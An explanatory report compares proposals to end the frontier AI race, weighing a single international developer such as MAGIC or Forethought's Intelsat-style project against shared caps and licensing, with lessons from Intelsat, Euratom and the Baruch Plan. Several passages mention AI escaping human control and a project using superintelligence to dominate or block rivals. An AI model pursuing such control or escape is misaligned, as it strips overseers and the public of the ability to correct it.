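# A single international AI developer or several under shared limits: how the proposed ends to the AI race compare

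## Why AI developers race and what could end the race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A few companies, the leading ones all American, compete to do that work, and many people inside them say that no company can slow down alone because of the competition. Researchers, and lately some of the companies, have proposed ways to end the race. The proposals differ on whether a single developer, owned or overseen by several states, should build the most advanced systems, or several developers should keep building them under limits that bind them all.

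AI developers are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work, though definitions vary. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research group Forethought adds that the AI must do this work more cheaply than human experts, and notes that many people use the term for something much less demanding. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans. It could follow AGI quickly, because an AI that can do AI research can help build its successor.

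### What it takes to train a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, computers process enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights so that the model predicts the text better. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

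Training the model, which produces the file, is the expensive part. Engineers measure the scale of training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

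An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, assuming it sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed. A hundred thousand H100s would need a month and would draw about as much power as 85,000 American homes.

The leading developers have far more than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, covering everything from experiments to answering customers' questions:

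| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

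This physical bulk makes rules conceivable, because an inspector can find a building full of chips, while algorithms and data change and are hard to see. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) base their case for regulation on this point in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, and add that cloud companies already track the size of the training runs they host. Skilled people are also scarce, and in 2023 very few organisations had both the expertise and the money for a state-of-the-art model. The same paper cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors in the world, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips.

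That count is now less certain. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At the rate assumed above, ten thousand chips could do that much computation in under ten months, and OpenAI's whole fleet of late 2025 could do it in about 40 hours. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another commenter replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Developers also need compute for more than the final training run. Epoch AI found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments. McCandlish's figure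 therefore weakens the case for a rule that looks only at the size of single training runs more than the case for a rule about who may hold large numbers of chips.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

The frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. In China, dozens of companies can build competitive models, from Alibaba and ByteDance to the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained a model entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can withdraw these "open-weight" models once they are released.

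Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on what is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same general score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. Its comparison since 2023 found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap may be as much as nine months and cites export controls as one of the causes. These estimates cover only publicly available models. The actual American lead is probably longer, since Anthropic alone has three unreleased internal models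 from August, September and November 2026, according to 凤凰网.

### Racing, and how it looks from inside

An AI developer is racing when it moves faster, or takes more risk, than it would if it had no rivals to fear. House buyers can face the same pressure. Suppose several people want the same house, and each would like a surveyor to check the roof first. A survey takes two weeks, and a bidder who waits may lose to one who doesn't. So they all bid without a survey, and somebody buys a house that may have a rotten roof. The bidders aren't reckless, but none of them can fix the problem by being careful alone.

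There are two ways to stop competing house buyers from skipping the survey. The seller can require one with every offer, so that nobody gains by skipping it, or the bidders can buy the house jointly, so that nobody is left to outbid. Shared limits on several AI developers work like the required survey, and a single international developer works like the joint purchase. The AI race is worse in one respect, because the buyer pays for a rotten roof, whereas an AI system that its makers cannot control could harm people who had no part in the race.

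*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of a real risk that automated AI research will push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. It says society may need "the option to buy time", but each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 4 August the number of signatories had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a press release from US congressman Josh Gottheimer's office.

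The statement makes a modest request. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it does not ask any company to slow down now, and a policy specialist who had spoken to many signatories told her that they did not want a pause. The statement also does not favour one developer over several. It is good evidence that people with strong commercial reasons to keep going feel trapped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the trap as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone risks losing.

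The proposals are international because the race is between countries as well as companies. A national law could hold Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to the same pace, but it would not bind a rival abroad, and American policymakers fear that slowing down at home would let China take the lead.

### Five possible endgames

A pause stops development for weeks or months, but the same rivals are still competing when it ends. An endgame is an arrangement intended to last until superintelligence has been built safely, or for as long as the world chooses to put it off. It need not be permanent. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, describes its terms as interim and calls for definitive ones within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A pause can also help bring about an endgame. One paper in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that the United States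 halt frontier development for a month, once AI crosses set thresholds, while governments draft treaties.

Under the sole-developer approach, only one organisation, owned or overseen by several states, is allowed to build frontier AI, and everyone else must stop. MAGIC, the consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, would do this work in a single secure facility, with a global moratorium on it elsewhere. Forethought's plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network, and the work would be contracted out to existing companies.

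Under a shared cap, several developers stay in business and all face the same limit on the size of training runs, on capability or on the speed of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a voluntary cap in November 2026. In Kaplan's account, each company would adopt common limits and not exceed them until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

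A licensing regime allows a developer to develop more capable systems if it obtains a permit under common rules and meets conditions such as audits and security standards. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds for training runs that show how licensing differs from a cap. Runs above the lower threshold would face monitoring, reporting and regular audits, much as a licensee would, while runs above the higher one would be illegal by default.

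Mutual deterrence needs no common authority. Each state threatens to sabotage or attack a rival's AI programme if it comes close to giving the rival a decisive advantage, and each holds back because it believes its rival's threat. Forethought mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the threats some countries could make against an American project that went ahead alone.

In a tiered regime, a joint laboratory works above a threshold and national developers work below it. The threshold could be based on computing power or on particular abilities. Another paper in Forethought's series argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially skill at AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether this is technically feasible.

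Discussions of "monopoly" often fail to distinguish three arrangements. A US-only government project that outlawed or outran all others would be a monopoly held by one country, and other states would have no say in it. MAGIC would be a monopoly held jointly, though members can share control unequally. In Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions but not the major ones, which need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The third arrangement is a ban, with no developer at all. It requires the same monitoring of everyone's chips as a joint monopoly, but it creates no central laboratory that somebody could seize and no advanced systems whose benefits members could share. A shared cap becomes such a ban if governments set it low enough.

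### Four tests

This report compares the arrangements on four tests. Verification burden is how much parties who do not trust each other must be able to check, and how deeply inspectors must reach into data centres, chip factories and software to do so. Political feasibility is how likely the governments and companies whose consent is needed are to give it. Concentration of power concerns who ends up controlling the most capable AI and what stops them from abusing it. Durability is how long an arrangement can survive cheaper training, changes of government and the temptation of a breakout, in which one party builds forbidden AI before the others can respond. Hausenloy and colleagues, for example, accept that their compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve.

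An arrangement can do better on one test by doing worse on another. Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks Washington would otherwise refuse to join, even though this makes the institution more lopsided. It leaves China out of the founding group for the same reason, but that denies the strongest outside competitor a founding member's vote.

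## How a single international AI developer would work

A sole international developer needs a rule that stops everyone else and an organisation that carries on the work. MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in October 2023, has both, as does "Intelsat for AGI", the plan that the philosopher William MacAskill drafted at Forethought in January 2026. MAGIC would hold AI near its existing level until researchers could prove that going further was safe. MacAskill's project would instead outspend everyone to get well ahead, then use its lead to slow down when that mattered most.

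### MAGIC: stop first, then build slowly

Under the moratorium, which comes first, each member state would order the cloud companies on its territory to refuse any training run above a set size. These companies rent computers to almost all AI developers. Members would check one another's enforcement. Developers could avoid this limit by buying their own chips, so members would also track chips, for instance in a "chip directory". They would deny advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Specialised AI, such as programs that read medical scans or detect fraud, would remain legal.

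Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as the best of the day, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They would try to redesign these models so that people could understand how the models worked and set firm limits on what they did. Existing models are "black boxes" whose developers can see the inputs and outputs but cannot explain most of the computation in between. If the redesign worked, the researchers would make the models slightly more capable and repeat the process. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

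Hausenloy and colleagues concede there is little evidence so far that such designs are possible. They also expect a "safety tax", meaning that safe systems may take longer to build and be less useful. Customers in a competitive market would prefer the unsafe ones, which is a large part of the argument for having no competitors.

The starting point is out of date because open-weight models much stronger than GPT-4 are now on computers all over the world. If governments founded MAGIC in December 2026, it would have to begin near the current frontier or spend years making safe versions of systems weaker than those anyone can download.

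Security would be extreme. The most sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, and each scientist would see only part of the work. Staff would accept background checks, monitoring of their lives outside work and the threat of prison for leaks, and they could not join similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb with about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor precedent, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the bomb to America's most important rival, the Soviet Union.

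Safety research could also do harm if it leaked. A method that gets the same performance out of a smaller black-box model might make a large one far more powerful, so MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with member states. Researchers would probably learn more slowly in one place than in separate groups trying different approaches. The proposal's fallback, a network of fewer than ten laboratories that each choose their own research, would be harder to secure and control.

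The fourth feature, collective support, conflicts with this secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues propose including as many countries as possible in the moratorium but limiting the advanced research to a small, carefully selected group of people. In return, member states would receive the results, starting with scientific discoveries from narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so this stage is fairly easy. Dividing the profits would be harder if MAGIC went on to build general systems that could do much of the world's paid work. Hausenloy and colleagues want an equitable division but give no formula.

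They also say that they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it, but they do sketch a sequence. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would first ban it at home. Those bans would become the basis for a treaty, which would create MAGIC. The leading companies would therefore have to stop before the shared laboratory existed and before any country outside the first group had agreed to anything.

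### Miotti's move from a facility to a ban

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. In October 2024 he and several co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. Governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions that could survive rivalries between states, and finally lay the scientific foundations for powerful AI under human control. The plan still included a joint laboratory, called GUARD. One commenter took the plan's core idea to be a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors.

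In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), Miotti asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and to seek an international agreement that does the same. Its members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. He does not mention a shared laboratory, exclusive or otherwise. He repeated the call for a ban that September in TIME, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

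This doesn't prove that he has given up on a facility, since a ban on superintelligence would leave room for a laboratory that studied weaker systems. But he supports the ban because he sees "no technical solution in sight" for keeping control of AI much smarter than people, and MAGIC could not build more capable systems without proof that they were safe. If he is right, that proof would not come for a long time, and MAGIC would in effect be a research institute that was banned from building more capable systems.

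### Intelsat for AGI: get ahead, then slow down

MacAskill would start with a small group, because small groups reach agreement faster. Some democracies would form a coalition, make a deal with the United States and then invite every other country. The founders would include the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies make products essential to the chip industry.

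MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to improve the chances that China will join. Taiwan could still become an ordinary member, and he suggests that it might get equity at a reduced price in exchange for its factories. Miotti points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced AI chips, so until Taiwan joined, the founders would depend on a non-member for their most important supply.

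Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project, although the draft treaty lets them seek approval for some runs above 10^27 FLOP. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, instead of setting up its own laboratory, and would own the models they made. A company that did not win the contract would have to stop frontier training but could buy non-voting shares in the project.

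The contractors would then train on a larger scale than anyone had before. Forethought suggests training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get decisively ahead and to make companies want the work. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants the project to start fairly soon because governments may refuse to put that much, let alone $10 trillion, into a single venture. Governments could also help in ways private investors cannot. They could promise to buy a very large number of chips at a future date, which would make it less risky for Nvidia and TSMC to expand production, and they could commission power stations and waive planning rules.

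Half of the data centres would be in the United States, where electricity is generally cheaper than in the other likely founding countries, and half would be on other founders' territory. Dividing the sites this way, together with kill switches and model weights split among the founders, would make it harder for the US government to seize the project.

All this would bring AGI sooner, as MacAskill accepts: "I would gladly trade earlier-AGI for the developers having more control". He calls his support for an international project tentative and his note a work in progress. He is sure that many of its specifics are wrong, and he does not plan to continue this line of research. In the 80000_Hours interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he said there was "a huge tension" between such a project and his wish to see power widely distributed. He defended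 the project mainly as safer than the US-only one he thinks would probably happen instead.

### What countries outside the project would get

Under the draft treaty, a country that does not join can still be "in good standing" if it shows that it has not tried to train models above the threshold without permission, and if it has not attacked member countries, by cyberattack or otherwise. In return, it could buy access to the models the project had opened to outsiders, trade in AI products and receive some of the profits. It would also get promises that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty and that it would receive a fair share of any resources that AI made newly valuable. A country not in good standing would get none of this and would lose all AI-related trade.

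The profits would come from the 10 per cent of equity that the treaty reserves for countries in good standing. Half of that equity would go to them in equal portions and half in proportion to population. If 180 countries qualified, the equal half would give each of them just under 0.03 per cent of the project. A country with a tenth of their combined population would get another 0.5 per cent. These shares are small, but the organisation's product could do essentially all the world's economically useful work.

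The proposal lists the right to buy frontier chips only as a benefit for members. A non-member in good standing could therefore use advanced AI but would have no guarantee of getting the hardware to build it. The project's members would also vote on its standing, so a country in a dispute with them would have no neutral judge.

MacAskill includes these benefits partly because he fears what excluded countries might do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says the first AGI project might quickly develop superintelligence and become, in effect, a world government. Countries that saw this coming might steal the model weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack the data centres. A share of the gains gives these countries a reason not to, because they could lose it. The promise about sovereignty is worth less, because a project powerful enough to make other countries want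 that promise could also break it.

### The two designs compared

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds frontier AI | Its own scientists | Existing companies under contract |
| Who must stop | All other developers of advanced AI | Other frontier developers in member countries, unless the project approves a run |
| China at the start | Possible joint champion with the US | Invited to join, but not a founder |
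| Pressure on countries that stay out | No advanced chips or chipmaking equipment | No AI-related trade, unless in good standing |
| First step in development | Make models at the existing level safe | Train models on 3 to 10 times more compute |
| Condition for going further | Proof of safety | Extensive testing, under a policy that two-thirds of the votes approve |
| Location | One neutral site | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |

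The designs also differ in how much ordinary business they would forbid, and MacAskill came to think that his own plan forbade too much. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he proposes giving the project a monopoly only on training runs that meet two conditions. The run must exceed a size threshold and aim at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or at something else potentially catastrophic, such as AI that can produce engineered pathogens. Another company could train and sell an equally large model for forecasting or policy advice, whereas MAGIC's size limit would make that model illegal.

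MacAskill singles out AI research because he thinks automating it would make progress too fast to control. The narrower monopoly would be easier for industry to accept and would give other countries less reason to race. But he acknowledges that someone might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with a little more training.

### The freedom to pause

A developer with no rivals could stop to find and repair a dangerous fault, then start again from the same position. If an American developer with rivals stopped for four months to do this, and had no better model in reserve, a free Chinese model could catch up with it. By one estimate, the best of these models was about three months behind in December 2026. The developer's American competitors would probably pass it sooner.

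MacAskill wants this freedom most during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. He writes that being able to stop for even a few months at a time could then be hugely valuable. A pause today would give human researchers a few more months, but once AI systems were competent researchers, their developer could also use a pause to put large numbers of them to work on safety. MacAskill thinks people could control or pay such systems while they were only around human level, even if their goals were not quite what their makers intended. He would therefore accept reaching AGI earlier in exchange for being able to stop once it arrived.

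He expects two other benefits. A monopolist could put effort into uses of AI that bring in less money or military power, and refuse to develop particularly dangerous ones, without losing ground to a competitor. It would also find it easier to keep its model weights secret. Strict security slows work down, which gives a company in a race a reason to do without it.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the project since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would be relatively muted. He also gives more weight to the possibility that commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In either case, a pause of a few months would be worth less, while the risks of concentrating so much power would remain.

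### Monopoly in law and monopoly in fact

A developer has a legal monopoly if a rule forbids everyone else to build frontier AI, and a de facto monopoly if others are allowed to try but cannot keep up. MacAskill says that most of the gains of an international project come from having either kind of monopoly while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A developer with a legal monopoly can pause for as long as others obey the rule, which could be years, while one with only a de facto monopoly can pause until its lead runs out.

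The proposed training runs give a rough idea of how long such a lead might be. Epoch AI estimates that the scale of frontier training grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a rival would need about eight months to match a run three times larger than its own, and about 17 months to match one ten times larger. The project could pause for roughly that long before a rival trained at the same scale. Better algorithms or stolen weights would shorten the lead, and a shortage of chips in the rival country would lengthen it.

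A de facto monopoly could also outlast any treaty. Forethought describes a project that reaches superintelligence first and then stops others from following, through sabotage, persuasion or force. Such a project would no longer need a law against competitors, and repealing the law would not restore competition.

Several countries can build AI together without either kind of monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of middle powers, or "bridge powers", that would sell reliable AI to industries that need control over their tools. Its precedents include Airbus, the European aircraft maker that broke into a market dominated by Boeing. Such a partnership would add a developer to the race. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) outlines a partnership between the United States and its allies that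 could grow into a monopoly by stages. It would run a pilot project in the second phase, increase its investment in light of the results, and then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last, so until then the partnership would have no legal control over its main foreign rivals.

MacAskill's project would be in the same position if China declined to join. The treaty would bind companies in member countries, but only the project's lead, helped by restrictions on trade and chips, would protect it from Chinese developers. The very large training runs guard against that outcome and would matter much less if China accepted the ban. MAGIC lacks this protection because it starts by halting increases in capability. If a major AI power stayed out and could still get or make enough chips, that country would take the lead while MAGIC was still trying to make the existing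 models safe.

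## What Intelsat, Euratom and the Baruch Plan show

Intelsat, the organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, held a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. It is probably the closest governments have come to the kind of project he proposes. Two schemes for nuclear technology were more ambitious on paper. The members of Euratom, a European community founded in 1957, made it the legal owner of their plutonium and enriched uranium but kept the right to use both. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

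### How Intelsat began

In 1961 the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick victory. In May he committed the country to a global satellite system as well as the moon landing. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States also wanted to gain influence in developing countries that might turn communist, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that would serve mainly rich countries. No ally was pressing for a share, but the United States chose to involve other countries because a jointly owned network would be better propaganda than an American one.

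The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 provided for a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with foreign partners. COMSAT gives 1 February 1963 as the date of its formation (COMSAT, 1978). Telecommunications carriers held half its shares and the general public the other half, and the President appointed three of its 15 directors.

In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. American negotiators had kept the talks small because they feared that the Soviet Union would stall any negotiation at the United Nations and that developing countries would insist on one vote per country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, so they settled for the best terms they could get.

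Each Intelsat member's votes matched its share of the investment, which depended on expected telephone traffic. Forethought reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) let later members take up to 17 per cent of the total, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. That would reduce a starting share of 60.1 per cent to 49.9 per cent, while a starting share of 61 per cent would fall to 50.6 per cent.

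A simple majority could settle routine questions if members failed to agree unanimously. For 14 important matters, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, a proposal needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which in practice meant the United States and at least some of the Europeans. After 60 days without agreement, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some decisions on satellite design, spending, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision for two months but not block it for good. The United States could not hold a valid meeting alone, because a quorum also required another 8.5 per cent. Members made most decisions unanimously.

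Intelsat's members owned the satellites and control equipment jointly, while each country could own its ground stations. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the hardware. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Whether Intelsat ever had a legal monopoly is less clear. The preamble to the 1964 agreement states the aim of a "single global commercial communications satellite system", and Forethought takes the interim terms to have ruled out regional systems. But none of the agreement's 15 articles expressly forbids members from launching a rival system, and any member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed. The early monopoly probably owed more to American technology and the US government's control of the rockets its allies would have needed, so it could last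 only until other countries caught up.

### How the monopoly ended

The United States obtained good terms in 1964 by promising to renegotiate them. The first agreement took two years from the passing of the Act. The second took four, from the opening conference in February 1969 until it came into force in February 1973, and the United States conceded a lot.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
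|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1% at first | No more than 40%, however much it used the system |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Other satellite systems | A single global system as the aim | Permitted through a set procedure |
| Voting | Weighted by share | One vote per country in a new assembly, with shares still counting in daily management |

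The Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. More serious competition came from Intelsat's own members and customers. Domestic satellite systems began to take business from it in the 1970s, and regional ones, such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s optical-fibre cables took over telephone calls between fixed points. Rich countries no longer needed Intelsat, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win over poor ones. The members privatised it in 2001.

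This was a reasonable outcome for satellites, because Intelsat had done what its founders wanted and Arabsat's satellite launch endangered nobody. An AI monopoly that broke up in the same way would have failed, because its purpose is to prevent rival developers. MacAskill could reply that his project needs to last only through the most dangerous period, and that more than a decade might be plenty of time. But Intelsat's founders had a technological lead that lasted for years, while the best American AI models are only months ahead of Chinese ones.

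### Forethought's four differences

Forethought lists four ways in which AGI differs from communications satellites:

- **Benefits.** It puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. Forethought thinks this makes agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. A larger prize also gives the leading country more reason to keep it.
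- **Military uses.** Satellites mattered to armed forces, but AGI would probably matter more, through intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. The United States might therefore refuse to share it. Forethought's answer is to restrict membership, or full technical access, to a few close allies.
- **Government involvement.** Government agencies developed much of the early satellite technology. Private companies lead AI development and own almost all the chips, so a joint project would be harder to set up unless governments quickly hired people who understood the technology.
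- **Dependence on allies.** The United States could have built the satellites alone, though it needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations. For advanced chips it depends on TSMC and on the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines. This gives allies more reason to expect a good deal and more power to hold out for one.

Forethought does not think that these differences undermine the model, and it does not claim that an international AGI project is desirable. The military difference seems the most serious. Intelsat could keep operating while national armed forces built classified satellite systems outside it. A sole AI developer could not allow that exception, because a military laboratory building frontier AI would be a second developer.

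Cost is another difference. Intelsat's founders planned to spend $200 million on the satellites and their control equipment, roughly $2 billion in today's money. MacAskill expects a single AI training run to cost $1 trillion, 500 times as much.

### Euratom: ownership with little control

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (Euratom) in March 1957. From 1955 to 1957, the six governments fought over France's proposal for a monopoly over the supply of nuclear materials. According to *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, from the historical archive CVCE, French negotiators said that a monopoly would guarantee equal access and make it easier to control how members used the materials. They also wanted Europe to have nuclear weight comparable to that of the United States and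 the Soviet Union.

On paper, France got most of what it wanted. Article 52 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) gives a Supply Agency the exclusive right to make supply contracts for ores and nuclear fuels, and an option to buy what members produce. Article 86 makes the Community the owner of "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. But under Article 87, anyone who properly holds the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, safety rules and the agency's option. The agency must also meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it.

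The exception for defence was even larger. Community ownership covers only material subject to Euratom's safeguards, and Article 84 exempts material that a member is processing for military purposes. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, less than three years after signing the treaty. Governments also continued to choose their own reactors and run their own nuclear programmes. The treaty had no expiry date, but Britain left Euratom in 2020 when it left the European Union.

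The Supply Agency did have some power over trade. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) describes how KLE, a German nuclear power company, sent the agency a contract for 400 tonnes of uranium in late 1993. KLE complained that the agency had missed a ten-day deadline and would sign only on certain conditions, and it asked the Commission to order the agency to conclude the contract. In a passage available on LawPlayer, the Commission replied that the agency was examining contracts one at a time, without imposing a general quota. So the agency could interfere with where a company bought its uranium, but this power fell far short of deciding whether Germany could have a nuclear industry.

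If a treaty made an international project the owner of every frontier model, but let governments and companies use the models without limit, the project would have about as little control as Euratom, and might have less. A power station has to keep ordering fuel, which gives the supplier some hold over it, whereas someone with a copy of a model can run it indefinitely. Control over the supply of chips would be closer to Euratom's powers, though chips last for years.

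Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, is jointly owned but has no monopoly. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. The British and Dutch governments now each own a third of the company, and German energy companies own the rest. Urenco competes with Russian, French and Chinese suppliers to sell to power stations, and has survived for more than 50 years without requiring other suppliers to stop enriching uranium. This is encouraging for Airbus-type partnerships, but Urenco didn't end competition in enrichment or keep the technology secret. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Pakistan still had to spend years building the machines, while someone who stole AI model weights would not face that delay.

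### Why the planners of 1946 preferred ownership to inspection

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, appointed five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. They first tried to design an inspection system. Seven weeks later, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard.

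Their first reason was technical. Much of the work needed to produce nuclear power is also needed to produce a bomb, so inspectors would often have to judge what the operator intended. They would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and track where scientists worked.

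The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want to work as inspectors. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind, and would not recognise a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Countries allowed to make bomb material for peaceful purposes would also suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would also run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Inspection would be much simpler, because anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". The Authority's researchers would also be the most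 likely to notice a new way of making a bomb.

The Authority's monopoly would have been partial. Countries and companies could have made medical isotopes, run small research reactors and generated power under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the Authority had treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from such reactors. MacAskill's later idea of a monopoly on only the most dangerous kinds of AI training would divide AI development in a similar way.

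They also planned for a country seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. Guards could do little against the host country's army, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country took those within its borders, the others would still have similar plants within theirs. MacAskill's proposal to put half of the data centres outside the United States is based on the same reasoning.

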